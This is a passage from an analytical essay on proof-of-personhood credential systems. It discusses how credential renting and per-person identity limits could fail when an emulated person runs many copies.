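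None of these designs prevents a holder from renting out a credential. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) says that the guarantees of such systems hold only to the extent that people cannot resell or share credentials, or have automated agents generate them. *Clear Human Web* accepts that a person may hand an account to a program, and limits the damage by allowing each person a fixed number of identities per site in a given period. This limit would work less well for emulations if each copy received its own allowance. A genuine emulation with 10,000 copies could then rent out 10,000 times as many identities as one human, all carrying a true statement of human origin.
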